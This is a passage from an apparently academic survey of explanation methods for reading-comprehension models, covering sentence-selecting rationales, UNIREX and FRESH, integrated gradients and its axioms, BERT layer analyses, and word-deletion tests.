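The weights must add up to one, so the model can't give every sentence a weight of zero. It lowers the total loss by assigning high confidence to sentences that lead to the right label and low confidence to the rest. The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on one sentence. Because the weights change smoothly, ordinary gradient descent can train the model. After training, the sentence with the highest confidence becomes the rationale, and its label becomes the answer.

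This method needs no human rationales, but Glockner and colleagues also trained a version that used them. They tested both versions on FEVER, MultiRC and movie reviews. In FEVER, a model decides whether a Wikipedia article supports or refutes a claim. In MultiRC, it decides whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true.

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT: accuracy (%) | Without human rationales: accuracy (%) | With human rationales: accuracy (%) | Rationale F1, without / with human rationales (%) |
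|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.1 | 90.7 | 79.7 / 91.9 |
| MultiRC | 67.7 | 66.8 | 69.1 | 21.4 / 46.1 |
| Movie reviews | 90.1 | 60.6 | 85.8 | 40.4 / 72.6 |

The loss of accuracy was close to zero on FEVER and small on MultiRC, although the MultiRC result without human rationales varied by several points with the random starting weights. The method failed on movie reviews. A negative review may praise the actors for several sentences before concluding that "the film ultimately fails", and a model that reads one sentence at a time can't tell which opinion is the final one. During training it also has to connect clear praise with a negative label, or learn to ignore praise.

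The good accuracy on MultiRC is suspicious, because every question in it is supposed to require at least two sentences. Glockner and colleagues found that the selected sentences often shared many words with the proposed answer. The selected sentence was part of the human rationale 79.4% of the time when the model correctly accepted a true answer, but only 36.2% of the time when it correctly rejected a false one. The model seems to have rejected answers mainly because it found no support for them.

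A single selected sentence is a poor rationale for such a rejection. The sentence is sufficient for the model to return "false", but the model did so because no sentence in the passage produced a higher score for "true", which depends on all the sentences.

A model that reads sentences separately also can't resolve a pronoun that refers to a previous sentence, and it must hold every candidate in memory at once. Glockner and colleagues tried pairs of sentences, but without human rationales the model selected a pair in at most 1.3% of cases.

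### Learning from marked sentences

Some datasets include human rationales. HotpotQA, which Yang and colleagues published in 2018, contains questions whose evidence is spread over several Wikipedia articles. It marks the supporting sentences as well as the answer, so a model can learn to produce both.

Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues (2020) used HotpotQA in this way in *FiD-Ex*. They numbered the sentences in each passage and trained T5, a text-generating model, to write the answer followed by the numbers of the supporting sentences, for example "False", then sentence 2 and sentence 3. Earlier models of this type instead wrote the rationale word by word and could invent sentences that weren't in the passage. To handle long passages, FiD-Ex encodes them in chunks and combines the chunks when it writes the output.

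Lakhotia and colleagues first trained the model on HotpotQA and a set of Google search questions, then on the target dataset. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with passages of more than 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the preliminary training raised accuracy from 73.7% to 76.3% and the F1 overlap with human rationales from 52.5 to 57.1. On MultiRC, accuracy rose from 78.7% to 79.8%, while the overlap fell slightly, from 72.3 to 71.8. Preliminary training helped more when labels were scarce. With 2,000 training examples from MultiRC, it raised the overlap from 65.9 to 68.8, although accuracy fell by about a point.

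These accuracies are much higher than Glockner and colleagues obtained on MultiRC, but the comparisons are with other models that produce rationales, so they don't show whether producing rationales lowers accuracy. A fair estimate of any loss would need the same T5 model trained only to answer. An older pipeline from the ERASER benchmark gives some indication of the loss when the answer has to depend on the selected sentence. It uses one BERT to select a sentence and another to answer from it, and it reached 65.0% on MultiRC, compared with 67.7% for an ordinary BERT.

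FiD-Ex avoids this drawback because it reads the whole passage before answering. It writes the answer before the sentence numbers, so the rationale plays no part in producing the answer. Citing sentences by number prevents the model from inventing evidence, but it can still cite a convincing sentence that had little influence on the answer. Training on human rationales rewards the model for citing the sentences a person would cite, whether or not they influenced its answer.

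In BoolQ and MultiRC, the model chooses between two labels. If a model instead had to mark its answer in the passage, a rationale used as its only input would also have to contain that answer.

### When the selected words become a code

A model that has to answer from its rationale can fail in a different way, by using the rationale as a code for the answer. In Lei and colleagues' scheme, the generator reads the whole review, so it can work out the rating itself. It could then select a comma when the rating is high and a full stop when it is low, and the encoder, which learns at the same time, could learn what each symbol means. The prediction would be accurate and the rationale only one symbol long, so the training loss would be very low, but the rationale wouldn't give a reader any reason for the rating. Two symbols are also enough to encode the answer to a true-or-false question.

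If the generator selected a comma to signal the answer to the encoder, the comma would be a sufficient rationale and a faithful account of what the encoder used. But it would omit the generator's reasoning, and no term in the loss function requires the selected words to be evidence for the answer.

Mo Yu, Jaakkola and colleagues described this failure in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019). They added another network that predicts the label from the words the generator leaves out, and trained the generator to make that prediction fail. A generator that selects only a comma is then penalized for leaving out the real evidence.

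The beer results make a crude code unlikely in the original experiment, since arbitrary punctuation marks would not fall in the right sentences 95% of the time. A subtler code could still pass that test. A model can select three words from a sentence about smell in many ways, and its choice can carry information that the words themselves don't express.

Glockner and colleagues' model is much less able to encode the answer in its choice of sentences because it scores each sentence without seeing the others. But it sees the question or claim alongside every sentence, so if the wording of a claim gives away the label, the model can answer from the claim and use almost any sentence as the rationale. On FEVER, the version trained without human rationales gave nearly the highest possible score to many sentences it did not select. Its F1 was 90.1 on the ordinary test set but 65.1 on one where the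 wording of the claim doesn't help. An ordinary BERT did equally badly, so the rationales hadn't prevented the model from using the shortcut.

### Separate and joint training

A code can develop because the two parts learn together. FRESH, a method that Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues published in 2020, trains them separately. An ordinary model first learns the task from full texts, and an explanation method scores the words in each text by their importance to that model. A new model then learns the task from only the highest-scoring words. The first model is not trained to pass information to the new one, so training does not tend to create a code. The selection could still reveal the label by accident, because it depends on the full text.

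In *UNIREX*, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) measured how much this reduces accuracy. They tested a variant of FRESH that scores words with integrated gradients, along with their own method, UNIREX, which lets the model read the full text. The table gives the results for the version of UNIREX with two separate networks.

| Dataset | Task | Ordinary model | FRESH variant | UNIREX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
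| SST | Sentiment of sentences | 93.8 | 78.8 | 93.8 |
| Movies | Sentiment of reviews | 95.3 | 94.0 | 94.3 |
| CoS-E | Common-sense questions, five options | 63.6 | 24.8 | 62.5 |
| MultiRC | Reading comprehension | 69.8 | 64.5 | 67.5 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 90.8 | 72.9 | 90.5 |

The scores are percent accuracy for SST and CoS-E and F1 for the others. FRESH lost little on movie reviews, which are long and repeat their opinions, but on CoS-E it was barely better than guessing. Chan and colleagues averaged all their results over five rationale lengths, from 1% to 50% of the words. In a short question, 1% is less than one word. A model allowed to use half the words would probably score higher than these averages.

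UNIREX keeps its accuracy because it doesn't force the model to answer from the rationale. An *extractor* scores the words, and the *task model* makes the prediction from the full text. Training minimises four losses together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha_c \mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} + \alpha_s \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \alpha_p \mathcal{L}_{\text{plaus}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ penalises wrong answers. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}$ is low when removing the rationale makes the correct label much less likely, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}}$ is low when the rationale alone supports that label about as well as the full text. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{plaus}}$ penalises rationales that differ from human ones. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}}$ have a lower limit. Without it, the task model could keep reducing its total loss by making the correct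 label ever less likely when the rationale is removed.

The extractor in the two-network version learns only from the human rationales. Selecting the highest-scoring words is a yes-or-no decision, as in Lei and colleagues' generator, so ordinary gradient descent can't use the other losses to train the extractor. The task model learns to depend on the words the extractor picks. Training therefore adapts the model to the explanation, which is the reverse of what a post hoc method does.

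On MultiRC, the adaptation was only partly successful. UNIREX's rationales were much more plausible than those that integrated gradients picked for an ordinary model, overlapping with human rationales at an F1 of 77.6 against 41.8. But there was no sign that they were more necessary. Removing them lowered the task model's confidence by 0.135, compared with 0.162 for integrated gradients, a difference well within the variation between runs.

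On the other four datasets, removing UNIREX's rationale lowered confidence more than removing the words selected by integrated gradients did. Part of this advantage arose because Chan and colleagues ran integrated gradients with 3 steps instead of the standard 50. On SST, the drop was 0.319 for UNIREX and 0.119 for 3-step integrated gradients, but using 50 steps raised the integrated gradients figure to 0.265. UNIREX has a clearer advantage in speed, since its trained extractor took less than a hundredth of the time per example that 50-step integrated gradients did.

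*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) trains the extractor with all the explanation losses. The method compares the words selected by the current scores with those selected after the loss has nudged the scores, and treats the difference as a gradient. On e-SNLI, adding the explanation losses lowered accuracy only from 90.5% to 90.3% and raised the F1 overlap with human rationales from 0.25 to 0.79. The gap between confidence from the full text and confidence from the rationale alone narrowed from 0.205 to 0.059.

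The more sensible rationales did not make the model better on unfamiliar data. On HANS, a test set designed to catch models that rely on word overlap, accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.1%. The rationales were also less reliable when the model was wrong. The model's confidence given only the rationale differed from its confidence given the full text by 0.157 on wrong predictions and 0.049 on correct ones. This is a serious weakness in an explanation method, since people often want an explanation because the answer looks wrong.

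Human rationales can also make a wrong prediction look well supported. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a select-and-predict model trained on such rationales picked out the negative words in "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description" but then predicted a positive review.

### New models and existing ones

All of these methods train a new model, so their rationales don't explain an existing model's answers. This objection is strongest for FRESH, which explains an ordinary model with an attribution method and then trains a replacement. Someone who wanted to understand the ordinary model could stop after computing the attribution scores.

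Glockner and colleagues' three best sentence-selecting models all got the same 2,314 of the 4,848 MultiRC test items right. An ordinary BERT had an F1 of 93.3 on these items and 11.8 on the 641 that none of the three got right. The same items are evidently easy for both kinds of model, but this is weak evidence that their answers rest on the same reasons, because a simple classifier based on word overlap also did far better on the easy items than on the hard ones.

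They then tested the ordinary BERT directly by removing every sentence in the human rationales from the passages. It still correctly rejected 81.8% of the false answers but accepted only 28.4% of the true ones. This fits the behaviour of the sentence-selecting model, which rejected answers when it found no support. The test on BERT thus supported a hypothesis about its general behaviour drawn from the sentence-selecting model. However, the sentence that one model selects for a particular question remains a poor guide to what another model used.

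Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, note that models with identical performance can have different internal mechanisms and contradictory attributions for the same input. This supports the objection to explaining one model by training another. They themselves conclude that developers should build explanations into language models from the start, because explanations added afterwards rest on tests the model was never trained for.

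Their argument applies directly to the deletion of words. To measure how much word $i$ contributed to an output $y$, one can compare the model's raw score for $y$ with and without the word:

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

Methods that measure a word's contribution by removing it put something in its place, such as a vector of zeros or a random word. If the model never saw such inputs in training, its output may reflect how it handles strange text more than what the word contributed. A model trained on complete SQuAD paragraphs has this problem when a researcher deletes words from them. BERT saw masked words in pretraining, but not during fine-tuning on SQuAD.

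Steerling-8B, a language model Madsen and colleagues built at Guide Labs, learns by reconstructing text in which a mask symbol replaces a random share of the tokens, from none to all. Masking a token to test its importance therefore gives the model input like its training data, but doesn't solve the problem of repeated evidence in passages like the one about the Broncos. The model also has a layer that splits each output score into contributions from more than 33,000 named concepts, plus a remainder that no concept explains.

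Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. That comparison doesn't show how much the explanations reduce performance, because the amount of training also differs. In a better test, Guide Labs trained models with and without the concept layer, using a wide range of computing power. Models with the layer performed slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with scale. Guide Labs was evaluating its own design, and it also defined the measures behind its claim that the models become easier to understand as they grow.

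The concept layer can also have a version of the code problem. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that carries hidden information about gender. The model's calculation would correctly show how much that concept contributed to an output, but the label would mislead readers.

Deleting words can produce unfamiliar inputs, which is a good reason to distrust a single deletion test but not evidence that such tests usually mislead. As a control, a researcher can delete the same number of random words. If only deleting the supposedly important words changes the answer, the strangeness of the text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A researcher who can retrain the model can also add masking during fine-tuning, as in earlier work that Madsen and colleagues cite. This takes much less compute than training a language model from scratch, but it still changes the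 model under study.

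## Scoring passage words with integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is a post hoc method that uses the model's gradients, which measure how much the output changes when one input number changes slightly. The software that computes gradients with respect to the model's weights during training can also compute them with respect to the input. Each word enters a question-answering model as a vector, often of several hundred numbers, each with its own gradient. Ramnath and colleagues combine these gradients into one score per word and delete the words in order of their scores.

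### Averaging gradients along a path

The simplest gradient-based score multiplies each input by its gradient. In a linear model such as $F = 3x_1 + 2x_2$, the gradients are the coefficients 3 and 2, and the products show exactly how much each input adds to the output. In a neural network, the product can be small even for an input that clearly matters.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a small example with a single input:

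$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function $f$ therefore rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the score is also 0, even though $x$ is the only input and has moved the output from 0 to 1. This problem is called saturation.

Answer probabilities also flatten as they approach 1. The gradient of a softmax probability $p$ with respect to its own raw score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. This flattening alone would shrink the scores of all words by a similar factor and keep them in the same order. Flattening inside the network is more harmful because it can affect some words and not others.

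Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging the gradient over a path from a baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$. They note that people also judge a cause by imagining its absence, and the baseline stands for that absence. The attribution for input $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the inputs move together in a straight line from the baseline to the real input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is how far input $i$ moves.

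In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues derived the method from properties that they think every attribution method should have. They took this route because they could not devise an experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model, or from the effects of feeding a model altered data. They call the properties axioms:

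- *Sensitivity:* if the input differs from the baseline in only one feature, and the two predictions differ, that feature receives a nonzero attribution.
- *Implementation invariance:* if two networks give the same output for every possible input, they receive the same attributions, however different they are inside.
- *Completeness:* the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output on the real input and the output on the baseline.

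Completeness implies sensitivity because, if the input and baseline differ in only one feature, that feature must receive the whole difference in output. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness because integrating the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input gives the total change in output. It satisfies implementation invariance because gradients depend only on the function that a network computes.

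Any path on which the inputs move steadily from baseline to real values would also satisfy these axioms. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal attributions to two inputs that play identical roles and have equal values. Shapley values instead switch the inputs from baseline to real values one at a time and average the results over every possible order. This also gives such inputs equal attributions, but the attributions can differ from those the straight line gives.

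Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with averaging over orders on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros. Along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients gives it an attribution of 1 and gives $x_2$ nothing. Averaging over orders gives each of them 0.5. They consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

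The example also shows that an attribution doesn't measure necessity. Setting $x_2$ to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0, although its attribution is zero. An unnecessary word can also get a positive attribution when evidence is repeated, as in the passage about the Broncos' pants. The function $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ equals 1 if either input is 1, so when both are 1, deleting one changes nothing. Integrated gradients still gives each an attribution of 0.5. This is an advantage over tests that delete one word at a time, which would score both as irrelevant.

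### Why not LIME, LRP or DeepLIFT?

Ramnath and colleagues chose integrated gradients because, according to Sundararajan and colleagues, the alternatives violate at least one of the first two axioms. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes DeepLIFT, which passes back the difference between the network's activity on the real input and on a reference input.

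| Method | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | No | Yes |
| LIME | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| LRP | Yes | No |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | No |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes |

DeepLIFT avoids saturation by measuring the change over one large step instead of the slope at a point. Its scores also add up to the change in the output, a property that *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) calls summation-to-delta and that amounts to completeness. But it combines these large steps layer by layer, so the result can depend on how the network splits up the calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two networks:

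$$f = \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ always have the same output. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$ the output is 1, and at the baseline of zeros it is 0. Integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ in both networks. DeepLIFT's basic rule gives the same values for $f$, but 2 and −1 for $g$. In $f$, the sum inside the outer ReLU changes by 3 − 1 = 2 while the output changes by only 1, so the rule halves both contributions. In $g$, that sum changes by 2 − 1 = 1, the same amount as the output, so the rule leaves the contributions unchanged.

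The sources disagree about which of the two axioms LRP violates. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper on DeepLIFT, argues that LRP reduces to gradient times input in networks built from piecewise linear units such as ReLU. In that case, LRP would satisfy implementation invariance and violate sensitivity, the reverse of what the table shows.

These arguments support the choice less directly than Ramnath and colleagues suggest. Ramnath and colleagues restate sensitivity as requiring a method to focus only on relevant features, but the original axiom covers only the case where a single feature differs from the baseline. A method can therefore satisfy the axiom and still rank the words of a passage badly.

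They also argue that LRP and DeepLIFT need a different implementation for each architecture, which would make the results for their four models incomparable. The axiom doesn't show that the results would be incomparable, because it applies to networks with identical outputs, and BiDAF and BERT often give different answers. The argument is still sound as a practical point, because LRP and DeepLIFT need rules for passing scores back through each kind of operation, while the same few lines of gradient code work for all four models.

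The case against LIME is weaker. Ramnath and colleagues list it as a "white-box" method, but it needs only a model's outputs. LIME fits a simple model to altered copies of the input. Sundararajan and colleagues object that these copies may all lie in a region where the function is flat, and that LIME takes a lot of computation for images. For text, LIME usually makes the copies by removing whole words, which changes the input substantially, and a passage has far fewer words than an image has pixels.

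### Why not attention?

Attention weights would take less computation, since the model already produces them. Ramnath and colleagues reject them partly because of *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Jain and Wallace trained recurrent networks with a simple attention layer on text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. They compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of importance, the word's gradient and the change in the output when the word was removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

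On questions about CNN news articles, the agreement between attention and gradients was 0.20, and between attention and word removal it was 0.16. On three sets of artificial question-answering tasks, the values ranged from 0.11 to 0.31. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, attention's agreement with gradients was much higher, between 0.48 and 0.84 on the same four datasets.

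They also searched for different attention weights that left the prediction unchanged. In a negative movie review, the trained model gave most of its attention to "waste". Moving the attention to other words, chiefly "was", produced essentially the same prediction. They conclude that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction.

This second result may only show that the model could have reached its prediction in more than one way. The model did use the original weights, so finding another set with the same output doesn't show that they were unimportant. Wiegreffe and Pinter published a reply in the same year, *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and word removal are themselves insufficient for interpreting a network, so attention's low agreement with them doesn't prove that attention is at fault.

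Their experiments also leave out the two-way attention that BiDAF and DCN use, so the evidence applies to the models of Ramnath and colleagues only by analogy. A better argument, which Ramnath and colleagues also make, is that the vectors have changed by the time they reach an attention layer, so a weight on the fifth vector is not a weight on the fifth word. The higher agreement for the network that processes words separately fits this explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues add that attention weights don't capture the influence a word can have on the output through other parts of a recurrent network.

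### From gradients to one score per word

Applied to a passage, the procedure has five steps:

1. Replace the vector of every passage word with zeros. This is the baseline input.
2. Scale the vectors back up to their real values in 50 equal steps, and compute the gradients of the answer's probability at each step.
3. Average the 50 gradients for each number in each vector, and multiply the average by that number's distance from zero. The result is a vector of attributions for each word.
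4. Take the Euclidean norm of each vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.
5. Divide each norm by the total, so that the scores add up to one.

The formula printed in the 2021 paper omits the multiplication in step 3, which would change the attributions if the code followed the formula. For $F = x_1x_2$ at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, with a baseline of zeros, the gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages 0.5 along the path, and the gradient for $x_2$ is $x_1$, which averages 1. Multiplying these averages by the distances from the baseline, 2 and 1, gives attributions of 1 and 1, which add up to the output of 2. Without the multiplication, the attributions are 0.5 and 1, so they don't add up to the output, and $x_2$ ranks above $x_1$ instead of tying with it.

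Omitting the multiplication has a further drawback for text. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, which the multiplication turns into low scores. The 2020 study of BERT by Ramnath and colleagues gives the same incomplete formula but includes the multiplication in its algorithm, so the omission is probably a slip in the notation and not in the experiments.

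The norm in step 4 discards the sign of the attributions. If word vectors had only two numbers, a word with attributions of 0.03 and 0.04 would raise the answer's probability by 0.07, and a word with −0.03 and −0.04 would lower it by 0.07, but both would have a norm of 0.05. A third word with 0.05 and −0.05 would make no net contribution, yet it would rank first with a norm of 0.07. A word that supports a rival answer can therefore receive a high score and enter the rationale. Taking the norm also loses completeness, one of the method's main attractions. The scores no longer add up to the change in probability, so a score of 0.2 doesn't mean that a word contributed a fifth of the model's confidence.

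A more basic gap is that the 2021 paper does not explain how it combines the start and end probabilities into one score. *MLRC 2020 Towards Interpreting BERT for RCQA*, the code repository of a group that tried to reproduce the 2020 study, offers some information in answers to the group's questions, apparently from the study's authors. According to these answers, they computed attributions for the start and end of the predicted answer separately and then added them. If they added the vectors before taking the norm, a word's positive effect on the start could partly cancel its negative effect on the end.

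According to the same answers, when BERT splits a rare word into several pieces, each piece gets its own score, and the word's score is their sum. Since norms are never negative, each extra piece can only add to the total, which may favour long or unusual words. The older models take whole words as input and don't have this problem, so comparisons between them and BERT could be slightly uneven.

Other implementations keep more of the information. *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, a tutorial for the widely used attribution library Captum, also applies integrated gradients to BERT on SQuAD. It reports separate attributions for the start and end of the answer, and it sums the signed values in each vector instead of taking the norm. *Explaining a Question Answering Transformers Model*, which covers the SHAP explanation toolkit, also reports separate attributions for the start and end.

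Its example is the question "What is important to us?" and a sentence containing the answer "to include, empower and support humans of all kinds". The start of the answer depended mostly on "what" and "important" in the question, while the end depended more on the passage, especially "kinds". Ramnath and colleagues score only passage words and report one ranking, so their method would not show the influence of the question or the difference between start and end.

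A weakness of Captum's version is that, at every step of the path, the code takes the highest start score in the whole text. Near the baseline, that score may belong to a different word from the one the model finally chose. The attributions then explain why the top score is high, which is slightly different from why the model chose this answer.

### The layers of BERT

In the 2020 study, Ramnath and colleagues used integrated gradients to find out what each of BERT's 12 layers does when the model answers a question. They treated the vectors entering a layer as the model's input and computed how much each passage position contributed to the answer from that layer on. They did this for SQuAD and for DuoRC, which has longer passages, averaging about 500 words. Among the five highest-scoring words in each layer, they counted how many also appeared in the question, how many belonged to the predicted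 answer, and how many were within five words of it.

| Share of the top five words (%) | SQuAD, first layer | SQuAD, last layer | DuoRC, first layer | DuoRC, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer words | 27.0 | 34.6 | 35.1 | 44.4 |
| Question words | 22.9 | 12.0 | 17.9 | 6.0 |
| Words near the answer | 9.5 | 13.7 | 27.5 | 33.7 |

They conclude that the early layers connect the question with the passage, while the later ones focus on the answer and the words around it. In one of their examples, the question is why the football club Polonia was relegated in 2013. In the first three layers, the top words include "relegated", "because", "Polonia" and parts of the answer, "disastrous financial situation". In the last three layers, words that support the answer replace them.

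The figures for question words and answer words fit this account, but those for nearby words are less convincing. At most ten words lie within five words of the answer, so if five words were picked at random from a SQuAD passage of 100 to 300 words, on average between 3% and 10% of those picked would be nearby words. The observed 9% to 14% is not far above that. In DuoRC the share is well above chance but doesn't rise steadily, going from 30.1% in the third layer to 15.9% in the eleventh and 33.7% in the last.

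BERT's design partly explains the growing share of answer words. The start and end scores come directly from the last layer's vectors, so the vectors at the answer's own position necessarily matter more in later layers. By the last layer, these vectors also contain information from the rest of the passage. A high score for "situation" in that layer means that the model used the vector at that position, but the vector's content may have come from "relegated" several layers earlier. Only the scores at the input are directly relevant to a rationale made of input words, and the 2021 framework uses those.

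On SQuAD, the attempted reproduction found the same direction of change as the original for two of the three word categories, though the percentages differed. From the input to the last layer, the share of answer words rose from 38% to 43% and that of question words fell from 22% to 10%. The share of nearby words stayed at about 33%, roughly three times the original figure. On DuoRC, answer words made up only 12% to 13% of the top five, compared with 35% to 44% in the original. The reproduction team used different training code, half as many steps and 1,000 examples per dataset, and the reproducibility challenge they submitted their report to rejected it. Even so, such large gaps suggest that the percentages depend heavily on implementation details.

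van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, had already studied the layers with a different technique. They trained small classifiers on the vectors from each layer, for example to tell whether a sentence contains evidence for the answer. They too found that BERT goes through phases, with general properties of language in the early layers and their use for the task in the later ones. A classifier of this kind shows that a layer contains certain information but not that the model uses it. Integrated gradients measures influence on the output, so the two methods complement each other.

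### Questions that ask "how many"

For "how many" and "how much" questions, Ramnath and colleagues' 2020 study found that a larger share of the passage's numbers ranked among the top five words in later layers than in the first. This was the study's most surprising result, because the answer to these questions is usually a number, and the model might be expected to discard the other numbers early as obvious wrong answers. On the 799 such questions in SQuAD, the share rose from 5.6% in the first layer to 17.7% in the eleventh, then fell to 15.5% in the last. On the 310 in DuoRC, it rose from 12.9% to 22.6%.

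For a question about how many times the Broncos had appeared in the Super Bowl, the correct answer, "eight", scored highly in BERT's later layers, but so did "four" and "second". BERT still answered 87.35% of the SQuAD questions of this type with an exact match, and its confidence was higher on those with several numbers in the passage (86.5%) than on questions of other types (80.4%). Ramnath and colleagues find it intriguing that BERT focuses on confusing words and still answers correctly, but they don't explain why it does.

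The missing sign may explain the increase. The probabilities for all positions add up to one, so anything that strengthens "four" as a candidate lowers the probability of "eight". The word "four" would then have a large negative attribution, which the norm would turn into a high score. If so, the later layers are comparing the candidates, and a wrong candidate whose probability is just below the answer's should rank near the top. The correct answer is also a number, and the count as described doesn't exclude it, so part of the increase may simply be the growing share of answer words. Repeating the count with signed attributions, and without the answer, would test both explanations.

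The reproduction also found an increase, from 6.6% to 9.9% on SQuAD and from 35% to 53% on DuoRC. The effect therefore seems real, although its size is again uncertain.

### The choice of baseline

Every attribution is relative to the baseline, and no passage is neutral in the way a black image is. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives a model output close to zero. For text they use zero vectors, because unimportant words tend to have vectors with small norms, but they admit that a zero vector doesn't correspond to any valid input.

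An output near zero does not determine which baseline to use. The function $x_1x_2$ is zero at both (0, 0) and (1, 0). For the input (2, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives attributions of 1 and 1, as before, while (1, 0) gives 0.5 and 1.5. Both pairs add up to 2 and satisfy all the axioms, but only the second ranks $x_2$ above $x_1$.

Captum's tutorial uses the vector of BERT's padding symbol, which fills up short texts to a standard length, as its baseline. This symbol is at least in the model's vocabulary, but models normally ignore padding, so a text made of it is also an unusual input. The tutorial replaces the question with padding too, whereas the algorithm in the 2020 study varies only the passage. The tutorial's version therefore explains how the question and passage together produced the answer, while the study's version explains how the passage did so once the question was given. Ramnath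 and colleagues did not compare baselines in either paper, so their results don't show how far the rankings depend on the choice of zeros.

The rest of the path raises the same difficulty. Halfway along it, every passage word has a vector of half the usual length, which generally isn't the vector of any word. The result is not a real passage, whereas a half-dark image is still an image. Sundararajan and colleagues criticise Shapley values for mixing real and baseline inputs in combinations that the network may never have seen, which could distort the attributions. Although integrated gradients avoids deleting words outright, it is open to the same criticism in a text model because it also gives the network unfamiliar inputs.

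### The number of steps

A computer can't evaluate the integral exactly, so it adds up the gradients at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to compare the summed attributions with the change in the output, and to add steps if the two don't match. Captum's code returns this difference automatically. Ramnath and colleagues used 50 steps and did not report the check for any of their models.

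Using too few steps can make the attribution inaccurate. In the saturation example, three equal steps from 0 to 2 give an attribution of 0.67 instead of 1, because only the first gradient is taken on the slope. With 50 steps, the attribution is 0.96 if the gradient at the corner counts as zero. This kind of error may have contributed to the weak results that Chan and colleagues obtained with 3 steps.

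The 50 gradient computations needed for a single answer take little computing time. Removing the words of a 200-word passage one at a time would take 200 runs of the model, though without gradients. Computing time becomes a problem in large studies, because analysing all 12 layers takes 600 gradient computations per question, or about six million for the roughly 10,000 questions in SQuAD's development set. The group that attempted the reproduction used fewer steps and examples because of limited computing power.

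In *Applying Multilingual Models to Question Answering (QA)*, San Joaquin and Skubacz (2022) studied a BERT-based model that judges whether a passage answers a question, but they could use only five examples per class. Full stops and commas were among the highest-scoring features for "answerable". This could have been an artefact of the method, so they replaced these marks with question marks and dashes, which had scored highly for "unanswerable". The model's confidence fell on many examples, and some predictions changed. The result suggests that the punctuation influenced the model, but they did not test whether replacing low-scoring characters had a similar effect.

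Integrated gradients scores each word separately, so even accurate scores don't show how words interact. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which later work has tried to address by computing attributions for pairs of words. If "white" matters only because "pants" follows it, integrated gradients divides the credit between the two words without showing that the importance of "white" depends on "pants".

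## Deleting words until the answer changes

Integrated gradients ranks the words of a passage but leaves open how many of them belong in the rationale. Ramnath and colleagues find the cut-off by deleting words until the answer changes:

1. Score every passage word and rank the words from highest to lowest.
2. Replace the highest-ranked word that is still in the passage with zero.
3. Run the model again on the altered passage and the original question.
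4. If the answer is the same, go back to step 2. If it has changed, which they call a *decision flip*, stop.
5. Return all the words removed so far as the rationale.

The ranking is computed once, from the full passage. For the question about the Broncos, BERT's answer changed after the algorithm removed both occurrences of "pants".

The "zero" in step 2 could mean a vector of zeros or entry 0 in the model's vocabulary, which in BERT is the padding symbol. Either way, a blank remains where the word was.

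### The smallest set of words

The algorithm is meant to approximate an explanation as Serrano and Smith define it, the smallest set of words whose joint removal changes the prediction. The idea is older than their paper. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, had already written it as an optimisation problem:

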